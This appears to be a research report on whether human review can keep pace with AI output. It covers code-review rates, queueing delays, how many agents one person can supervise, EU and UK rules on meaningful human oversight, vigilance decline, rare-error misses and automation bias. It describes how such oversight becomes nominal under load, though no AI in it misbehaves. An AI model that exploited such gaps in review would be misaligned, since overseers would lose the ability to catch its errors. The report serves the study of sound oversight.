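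Text from language models may also be slightly denser. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a program that predicts reading times to compare human texts with AI rewrites. The predicted time per word was longer for the rewrites because they tended to use longer and rarer words. But the rewrites were also shorter, so the predicted time for the whole text was a little lower.

### Inspecting code

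People review code much more slowly than they read prose. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal method from IBM. About four people study the code separately, then go through it together while one of them explains it. For operating-system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for the preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, a thousand lines would take each person nearly 15 hours, or 59 working hours for a team of four. Inspections of business application code went four to six times faster. Fagan advised sessions of no more than two hours because teams find fewer errors after that.

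Fagan reports that inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors in one project at the insurer Aetna. Testing found the rest, and nobody found any more in six months of use. However, this was a single program of 4,439 statements, and IBM was promoting the method.

The usual advice on review speed comes from a study at Cisco, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code in total. The summary recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. Conley's blog post on the study quotes its finding that reviewers working faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

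SmartBear, which sells the tool that Cisco used, did the analysis with Cisco. The study counted defects found per thousand lines, but nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may go quickly through code because it is simple and has few defects, in which case slowing down would gain them little. The totals also work out at 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, so either the typical review exceeded that maximum or a few very large reviews raised the average.

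Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used better controls. They analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from a training method in which developers review their own work. Review speed still mattered after they accounted for differences in developers' ability. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. But these developers already knew what the code was supposed to do, and a person reviewing an agent's work may not.

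So reviewers miss a lot even at the recommended pace. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes.

Reviewing a 500-line change at 200 lines an hour takes two and a half hours. At ten tokens a line, a model that generates 69 tokens a second could produce the change in 72 seconds, which is about 125 times faster. (An agent would take longer because it also has to work out the change and run the tests.) The same model generates prose only 13 times faster than a person reads it, so most of the gap for code comes from the work of understanding the code.

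These rates are rough ceilings and do not predict how long reviewers will spend. *DeputyDev* (2025), a trial of an AI review assistant, found almost no correlation between the number of lines changed and review time (0.095, 0.052 and 0.004 in its three groups). This may be because some small changes need long reviews, as when a two-line change to a payment system takes all afternoon, or because reviewers give every change the same quick look. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations.

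Reviewers may slow down when they believe a machine wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Practitioners looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer. Their eyes moved in equally small steps whether or not the code was labelled, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness. The researchers planted faults but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

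### What makes reviewing faster

A person's bit rate hardly changes, but how much they can usefully review in an hour can change a great deal. Expertise helps because an experienced programmer can take in forty lines of code as a single chunk, as a chess master does with a familiar group of pieces. Shared background similarly lets people convey the same thing in fewer words. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly discussed the same abstract figures. They first described one figure as someone ice skating with both arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds they just called it "the ice skater".

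That evidence is indirect, since neither example involves timed reviews. The evidence for the opposite case is more direct. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of short programming contests, found that participants couldn't reliably judge AI output in fields they did not fully understand. AI makes this problem more common because it lets people produce work well outside their own field.

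A reviewer also has to understand the reasons for a change, which *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists among the known difficulties of review. A human author can usually explain them. Osmani writes that when an agent has discarded its reasoning, the reviewer has to reconstruct an intention that nobody wrote down. He proposes having the agent attach a record of what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out.

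In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had added such notes to the code beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to stop thinking. After reading 300 of these reviews, the analysts favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. However, people wrote all of these notes, and an agent's notes can be fluent but wrong.

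With a predictable format, the reviewer doesn't have to work out what each passage is for, a step Naito calls triage. Fagan similarly gave inspectors checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had found, so that they knew where to look first. Small changes help because the reviewer has fewer interactions to keep in mind. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research linking larger pull requests to less effective review, and other studies in which reviewers paid more attention to the files that came first. However, some of the contest participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* preferred small contributions but accepted larger ones when time ran short.

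Reviewers save the most effort on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. A person factoring 8,051 by hand might divide it by each prime in turn and succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A completed sudoku is similar, and so is a bug fix if a good test fails before the fix and passes after it. Formal verification goes furthest, because a small program checks the proof. Reviewers of such outputs can ignore the machine's search, so its length hardly matters.

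Professional work has less of this advantage. The experts in GDPval estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, so the 109 minutes of review came to about a quarter of the time needed to do the work. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster than the experts. But the picture changes once an expert reviews each deliverable and redoes the 61% that did not beat the human version. The total time per task is then

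model time + 109 minutes + 0.61 × 404 minutes

which is about 360 minutes, or only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. Letting the model try again after each failure raises that to 1.39. OpenAI sells the models, so it had no commercial reason to make these numbers small. Newer models fail less often, but as Lijo calculates, even a model that never failed would be limited to 3.6 times if the expert still spent 109 minutes on each review.

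Lijo's formula also suggests that making outputs easier to check improves quality more than making the model more accurate. As long as checking is worthwhile, the share of faulty drafts that get past a well-informed reviewer equals q†, which doesn't depend on the model's fault rate. With a better model, the reviewer finishes sooner but lets through just as many faults. Halving κ, the time it takes to find a fault, roughly halves the number that get through.

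### Outputs that stay slow to check

This shortcut doesn't work for long arguments. If an argument has 50 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. One wrong step can invalidate the conclusion, so checking only half of them leaves a lot of doubt. Checking whether any two of the 50 claims contradict each other would also mean comparing 1,225 pairs.

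Even a mathematical counterexample can take a lot of work to check. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used AI to settle a question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. Asking models to criticise the proposed solution took twelve and a half hours of model time and didn't catch every error. The researchers conclude that the collaboration mostly moved human effort from producing arguments to verifying them.

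Designs are hard to review because the fault is often something missing. In Fagan's Aetna project, about half of the errors were errors of logic, and most of those were omissions. To find an omission, a reviewer has to know what ought to be there. A design may also not fail until people have built and used it, so there is no quick test at the time of review. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical account of how human effort grows with the size of a task, puts product strategy and frontier research in its hardest category because a person has to both specify what is wanted and judge the result, and finding that a strategy is wrong doesn't show what the right one is.

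Plausible prose with rare errors may be the most deceptive case. In the old reading tests, the wrong word looked wrong, but an invented sales figure looks like any other, and careful reading can't expose it because the information needed to check it is in another document. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes the general point that generation produces plausible output, while verification has to establish that the output is reliable. It adds that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work of reconstructing its argument.

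A 5,000-word report might make 100 factual claims, one of them false. Reading it takes 21 minutes at 238 words a minute. If looking up each claim takes five minutes, checking them all takes another eight hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer who reads the report closely and finds nothing wrong has learned very little about whether it contains a false claim.

### How far the neuroscience supports the practical claim

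The experiments on human processing support part of the case. People make deliberate choices one at a time, so a reviewer can't look up all 100 claims at once, and the research on speed reading gives no reason to think training will let anyone read 4,500 words a minute with full understanding. An organisation that multiplies its AI output therefore has to add reviewers, make each output easier to check, or accept less thorough review.

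Timed work, such as the 109 minutes in GDPval and the 200 lines an hour in Kemerer and Paulk's study, is better evidence of a bottleneck than the figure of 10 bits per second, which can't show that review is impossible. In this report's example, a person who could read instantly would save 21 minutes out of nearly nine hours. Linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it would save an ordinary reader six hours and 40 minutes if it cut each check from five minutes to one.

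## What happens when output arrives faster than people can review it?

Delays begin well before a reviewer runs out of hours. Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 changes a day, and changes arrive at random times at an average of 8 a day. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the reviewer can clear per day and λ is the number that arrive. That comes to half a day here, although the review itself takes only a tenth of a day on average.

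| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a verdict | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | no steady state | keeps growing |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9 adds half a day to the delay, and going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine days. Work arrives unevenly, and a reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for a rush on Friday. At 8 arrivals a day, the reviewer has enough spare time to clear a rush quickly, but at 9.9 it takes weeks, and more rushes arrive in the meantime. Even at exactly 10 a day, when arrivals match the reviewer's capacity, the backlog never settles because idle hours can't be recovered.

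Sharing one queue among several reviewers shortens the wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the standard formula for this case. By that formula, each change takes about 0.28 days when two reviewers share a queue of 16 arrivals a day, but half a day when each has a separate queue of 8, because one reviewer is sometimes idle while the other has a backlog. Sharing doesn't increase the number of changes they can review in a day, so they still fall behind at 20 arrivals a day.

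Delays also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model AI-assisted work with a more general formula for the mean wait before a review starts:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing, m is the mean review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by m. The simple model assumes c is 1, which gives a wait of 0.4 days at 8 arrivals. If every review took the same time, the wait would halve to 0.2 days. If a few very long reviews raised c to 2, the wait would be a full day.

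Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI assistance makes this variation worse. In their example, which uses illustrative inputs rather than measurements, a task done by hand takes about an hour. With AI, a person checks a draft for half an hour, but 15% of drafts have an error that gets past the check and later takes over two hours to repair. The average task takes less human time with AI, 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, it waits 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, compared with 33 by hand. The wait and the work together still take about 93 minutes either way. When tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours, the wait is also shorter with AI.

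A team that is already overloaded gains from AI only if checking the drafts and fixing the errors that checking misses takes less human time than doing the tasks by hand. The time the model takes to write a draft doesn't affect this. With the same numbers and 1.1 tasks an hour, the team would have to use AI for at least 61% of tasks to stop the queue growing. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the queue would grow even if the team used AI for all of them.

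### Backlogs, skipped items and shallower review

Suppose 20 changes arrive every day, each needs 48 minutes of review, and the reviewer has eight hours. The reviewer can properly review only ten. If neither the arrivals nor the hours change, there are three possible outcomes, which teams can combine: the other ten join a backlog, the reviewer approves or rejects them unread, or every change gets 24 minutes instead of 48.

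Only the backlog keeps review as thorough as before, but after 50 working days it holds 500 changes, which would take another 50 days to review. A backlog also doesn't work for actions that can't wait. *SARC* compares the expected wait with how long the action can still be undone. If an agent's payment can be recalled for two hours and the queue takes half a day, the reviewer sees the payment too late to recall it. The framework therefore blocks any action that nobody can review in time, which prevents harm but leaves the work undone.

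Skipping items and reviewing the rest less closely can even be rational. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. The reviewer first judges how risky a draft looks, from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations, and checks it only if the chance of an error exceeds

cost of the delay caused by an hour of review ÷ (rate at which review finds errors × cost of a missed error)

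As the queue lengthens, delay does more harm and the threshold rises, so the reviewer accepts a higher risk of error. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes drafts with a 30% chance of being wrong, just when wrong drafts are most frequent. This happens in the model even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless.

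Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Review load and undetected errors

Naito writes the condition for keeping up as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. With 20 changes at 48 minutes each, V × L is 16 hours and C is 8, so the reviewer can properly cover half of the load.

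L includes all three parts of Naito's account of review: triage (working out what kind of statement each passage is), judgement and response, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of load. A patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references takes an examiner far longer than one with three claims and ten pages. L also includes the time spent writing a reasoned rejection, even if the examiner saw at once that the application should fail.

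If a share p of outputs is faulty and review catches a share d of the faulty ones, the number of undetected errors is

V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a team receives 10 changes a day, 10% are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of those. They catch 0.6 errors a day and miss 0.4. If volume doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they catch 0.8 a day and miss 1.2. Three times as many errors get through, yet the team records more caught errors than before. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they see, so they may not notice that review is getting worse.

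More accurate models lower p, but total errors still rise if volume grows faster than p falls. In Naito's example, an agency's applications triple while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### When growing load overtakes capacity

Suppose the load V × L starts at W₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, so that after t years it is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows by a fixed amount each year, as it would if an office hired the same number of reviewers annually, so it is C₀(1 + at). Let s be the initial slack, C₀/W₀. Load catches up with capacity when

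(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and an office hires a fixed number of reviewers each year, the load will eventually exceed the office's capacity, however many it hires and however much spare capacity it starts with, because compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth. With twice the capacity it needs, 30% annual growth in load and no hiring, an office reaches that point in ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. If it adds reviewers equal to a tenth of its original staff each year, it takes about 3.9 years.

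Naito uses the same 30% growth rate to compare remedies when there is no further hiring. Doubling capacity gives the office another 2.6 years before the load exceeds it, because the load takes that long to double. Permanently cutting the load by 95% is like multiplying capacity by 20, a little over four doublings, and gives the office another 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more over the long run. If growth falls from 30% to 15%, the office with twice the capacity it needs has 5 years instead of 2.6. If capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, the load never overtakes it.

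Capping how much reviewers accept protects the depth of review, but the excess then has to be turned away. If the amount people wanted to submit grew 30% a year for ten years, an office that still accepted only its original load would take about 7% of it. Naito's proposal to put a price on heavy submissions is an attempt to ration openly.

### How well the premises hold

The inequality is hardly in doubt, since nobody can do 16 hours of review in eight. But Naito calls the model uncalibrated and takes none of its growth rates from measured review loads. In his simulation of an institution that only adds reviewers, the median time for demand for review to overtake capacity is year five. That result depends on the ranges he assumed and is not a forecast for any real office.

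The weakest premise in Naito's argument is that load keeps compounding. His main evidence is that researchers who post preprints produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers after adopting language models, depending on their field and background. He notes that these are one-time rises, not annual rates. His suggested growth rate of 10% to 27% a year while adoption spreads is plausible, but growth from adoption will end once everyone uses the tools, unless the tools keep improving. Output is growing faster in some places for now. Danjou, for example, was on course to merge nearly twice as many changes in 2026 as in 2025.

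There is no direct evidence that L is growing, and it could fall. Review time per item would have to drop by 23% every year to offset 30% annual growth in volume. Attaching evidence to each change can produce one drop, perhaps a large one, but repeating that every year is much harder. If L stays constant, Naito's simulation gives a much milder result. An institution that also limits submissions does not run out of capacity in the 30 simulated years.

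Naito also assumes that anyone can submit and that nothing ties the number of submissions to what reviewers can handle. That describes a patent office or an open-source project, but not a company whose own agents write the code, because the same employer controls the agents and the reviewers. Reid and colleagues advise such organisations to set a maximum review load per reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. A company can therefore avoid overload, though it gives up some output.

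The last premise is that a person has to do the review. If we could trust machines to check the output, review capacity could grow as fast as output, and Naito's conclusion wouldn't follow.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

People who run AI agents also have to answer questions, correct mistakes and give out new work. Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many agents a person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

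fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too low. IT, the interaction time, is how long a person then needs to get the robot going again. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or seven agents. After attending to the first agent, the person spends five minutes on each of the other six and returns to the first as its 30 minutes run out.

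This schedule keeps the person busy 100% of the time, so if agents need help at irregular moments, the queue formula implies that their waits will grow without limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would mean about five agents instead of seven.

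Cummings and Mitchell also tested the formula. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones, and some had more automated help than others. The researchers measured how long drones waited because the operator was busy with another one, and how long they waited because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. The unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds and the queueing only 35. Their revised formula adds this waiting time, WT, to the time each drone needs:

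fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

This lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop came with the most automated system, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People using a system that recommended ways to smooth out the workload became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each system. In the earlier example, if each agent waits five minutes before anyone notices that it needs help, the fan-out drops from seven to four.

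Other results vary widely with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, people directing simulated robots in a search gained little from having more than about eight. For a search-and-rescue robot, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 if the robot could plan and 1.66 if it couldn't.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older models were too optimistic because they relied on neglect time, which mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how the person chooses to divide attention. Across three experiments, a model that separated the two predicted fan-out better. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups lets one person handle more of them but makes each robot harder to see and direct.

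### Developers with several coding agents

Developers who run several coding agents at once report numbers at the lower end of this range. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly work this way. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. The most each person had run was usually between three and eight, although one had sent small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

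The interview findings resemble those of the drone experiment. People most often missed agents' questions and errors, which needed an immediate response, and some people returned to a session to find it had been stuck for a while. One developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

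The time between questions isn't really free either. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people waiting for coding agents described keeping an eye on the agent while trying to do something else, since it might finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. The fan-out formula assumes they can forget about the agent until it needs attention.

Better tools help with part of the problem. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans tasks, tracks progress and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers worked on sets of six small coding tasks with and without it, for up to 20 minutes each time. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and people completed 63% more tasks per minute. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting agents.

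The participants also didn't have to review or merge any code, so the 63% measures how fast they got agents to produce work that met a light check. Full review would greatly change the result. If each of the seven agents in the fan-out example wrote a 500-line change in its 30 minutes, they would deliver 12 changes an hour. At two and a half hours of review per change, keeping up would take 30 full-time reviewers.

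When several agents share one person, each answer the person gives also delays every other task in line, according to the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). The agents should therefore search longer for information themselves when the person is busy, and one central system should decide which question the person sees next. How often an agent asks is a poor way to judge it, according to the paper, because a well-designed agent may ask more often and still be less of a burden overall, for example by withdrawing a question once it has found the answer.

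### Longer runs and longer checks

Agents that can work alone for longer have a higher neglect time, so by the formula one person can manage more of them. But a longer run usually leaves more to check. Suppose a person needs three minutes to recall what an agent was doing, plus one minute to check every 15 minutes of its work. After a 30-minute run, the person spends five minutes on both, and the fan-out is seven. After a five-hour run, they spend 23 minutes, and the fan-out is 14. The fan-out never exceeds 16, however long the runs get, because checking takes a fifteenth of the time the agent worked.

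How much checking time grows with the length of a run depends on the task. If a good test can show whether the result is right, a five-hour run may take hardly longer to check than a short one, and the fan-out can go far beyond 16. If the reviewer has to follow the whole chain of decisions, checking time can grow faster than the length of the run, since a wrong turn in the first ten minutes may affect everything after it. Olsen and Goodrich similarly warned that when robots need less frequent but much more elaborate instructions, the extra effort can cancel the benefit of leaving them alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that autonomy can increase the number of systems one person supervises while shortening the time available to intervene.

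An agent may quickly finish a task that would take a person all day. In GDPval, GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to complete an average task, while an expert took 109 minutes to grade the result. Putting those times into the formula gives a fan-out of 1.04, so a single agent produces enough work to keep a reviewer busy almost all the time.

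## When does human review stop being meaningful?

An overloaded reviewer can still approve everything on time, so a rule that only requires approval is easy to satisfy without meaningful review. European lawmakers have tried to prevent this by listing what the reviewer must be able to do.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others are listed in Annex III, which includes systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. An agent that writes ordinary business software is not on the list.

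The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

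For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the double check is disproportionate under the law. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4%. The second check helps less if both people defer to the same on-screen score.

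None of this applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed that date. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to product-related systems from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

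Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A company can't avoid this rule by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's result. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

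Britain has revised its version of this law, and since February 2026 organisations have had more freedom to automate important decisions if they add safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The test is still whether a person was meaningfully involved. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says the person should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind it. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Writing the software doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because the designer never sees the individual case.

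A review that someone requests after an automated decision is a different safeguard, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention. It can correct a decision, but only for people who know about it and ask for it.

| Condition | EU AI Act | ICO's draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | no minimum | before the decision takes effect, but no minimum |
| Information | understand the system and interpret its output | consider the relevant data and factors |
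| Competence | competence and training | trained to understand logic, limits and risks |
| Authority | power to override or stop the system | discretion and authority to alter the decision |

### Rules on time and volume

Two regulators recognise that time affects human review, but neither specifies a number of minutes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a guide to human oversight, tells organisations to give reviewers enough time and notes that recognising a driver in a photograph takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The Dutch regulator has warned that time pressure on an employee can affect the decision, according to Privacy-Web's *Betere besluitvorming met AI*.

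American health insurance rules are similar. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so. The state sets no minimum time for these decisions, only a maximum, which is generally five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

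Limits on review volume exist in other fields. Under US federal laboratory rules, a person who screens cervical smears by microscope may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Congress tightened laboratory law in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked screeners were missing cancers.

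A cap like this suits slides because they are fairly alike. It would work poorly for software changes, whose length is a poor guide to how long they take to review. Reviewers can also easily fake a minimum time by leaving the page open. Inspectors would have to measure whether reviewers catch errors, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily do that. Inspectors can check that a "stop" button exists much more easily than they can check that somebody would press it at the right moment.

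Without a rule on volume, an employer can believe it has human review when it mostly doesn't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and clicked. In one case, the tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all of them, but read the greens and some of the ambers, and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Review was therefore meaningful for the candidates marked green but only nominal for those marked red, who most needed it.

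### Attention during long watches

Psychologists have studied tired and inattentive checkers since the 1940s. In experiments for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement.

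How much people's ability to tell signals from non-signals declines over time depends on the task. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See et al., 1995) combined 42 studies and found that the decline varied with how fast events arrived and whether the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

A person who watches agents work and waits for one to go wrong is closer to the position of Mackworth's subjects than someone reading a report, who sets the pace, can go back, and always has something to do. Air crews and plant operators have had that monitoring job for decades, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described its central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't follow the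 computer's rules in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

"Impossible" is too strong a word for human review when results are easy to check, such as a factorisation or a bug fix with a good test. It is more accurate when the output can look acceptable and still be wrong.

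### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles checking baggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the pictures were no harder.

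People may miss rare targets partly because they press the wrong key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely went away. It returned in later experiments with harder images, even when people could correct themselves, so pressing the wrong key can't be the whole explanation.

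The effect also occurs among experts. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this by adding 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Because the cancers were the same, the difference came from the conditions of the search.

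One might expect the problem to be laziness, but a careful reviewer would also become more reluctant to report a fault as faults become rarer. Suppose a share p of outputs is faulty. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should flag an output only if the evidence is more probable for a faulty output than for a sound one by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

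If missing a fault is as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear in a faulty output than in a sound one. The required factor is 1 when half of the outputs are faulty, 9 when a tenth are, and 99 when one in a hundred is. A suspicious sentence that would justify rejection in the first case would be far too weak in the last. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, however, the factor for one in a hundred is back to 1. Reviewers who suffer for every delay and seldom hear about the errors they missed will require far too much evidence before rejecting an output.

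Higher AI accuracy therefore makes each remaining error more likely to get through. At Wolfe's miss rates, if a model's fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of faults in 1,000 outputs falls from 100 to 10, but the number missed only falls from 16 to 3. That is still a clear improvement, but if the organisation responds by producing ten times as many outputs, there are 100 faults again and reviewers miss 30 of them, nearly twice as many as before. Wolfe's miss rates come from searching pictures and should not be expected to hold for code or contracts. But reviewers would still miss more of the 100 faults than before as long as the miss rate rises when faults become rarer.

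The remaining errors may also be different in kind. A weak model makes mistakes that anyone can see, such as broken sentences or code that doesn't run. Better training removes those first, and the errors left tend to be invented figures or subtly wrong assumptions. The surrounding text is also fluent, and Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process. A reviewer who sees one real fault a month also has few chances to learn what faults look like.

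Making faults less rare helps reviewers catch them. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from non-targets but were less willing to report them. Short bursts of searches with many targets, and feedback on every answer, reduced the misses. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the Dutch regulator says in draft guidance that organisations can track how often reviewers reject the system's output and test reviewers by planting false outputs. Adding 10 planted faults to 100 outputs that contain one fault raises the share of faults from 1% to 10%, but it also adds a tenth to the review load, a noticeable increase for an overloaded team.

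### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias has a different cause. The reviewer may look properly, but the machine's answer is already on the screen and affects what they see. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 46% among the most experienced.

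Doctors trained in using AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with at least 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model available. For one group, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group given sound advice scored about 85%. The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. But the training did not enable them to filter out the errors, which casts doubt on a law that only requires overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

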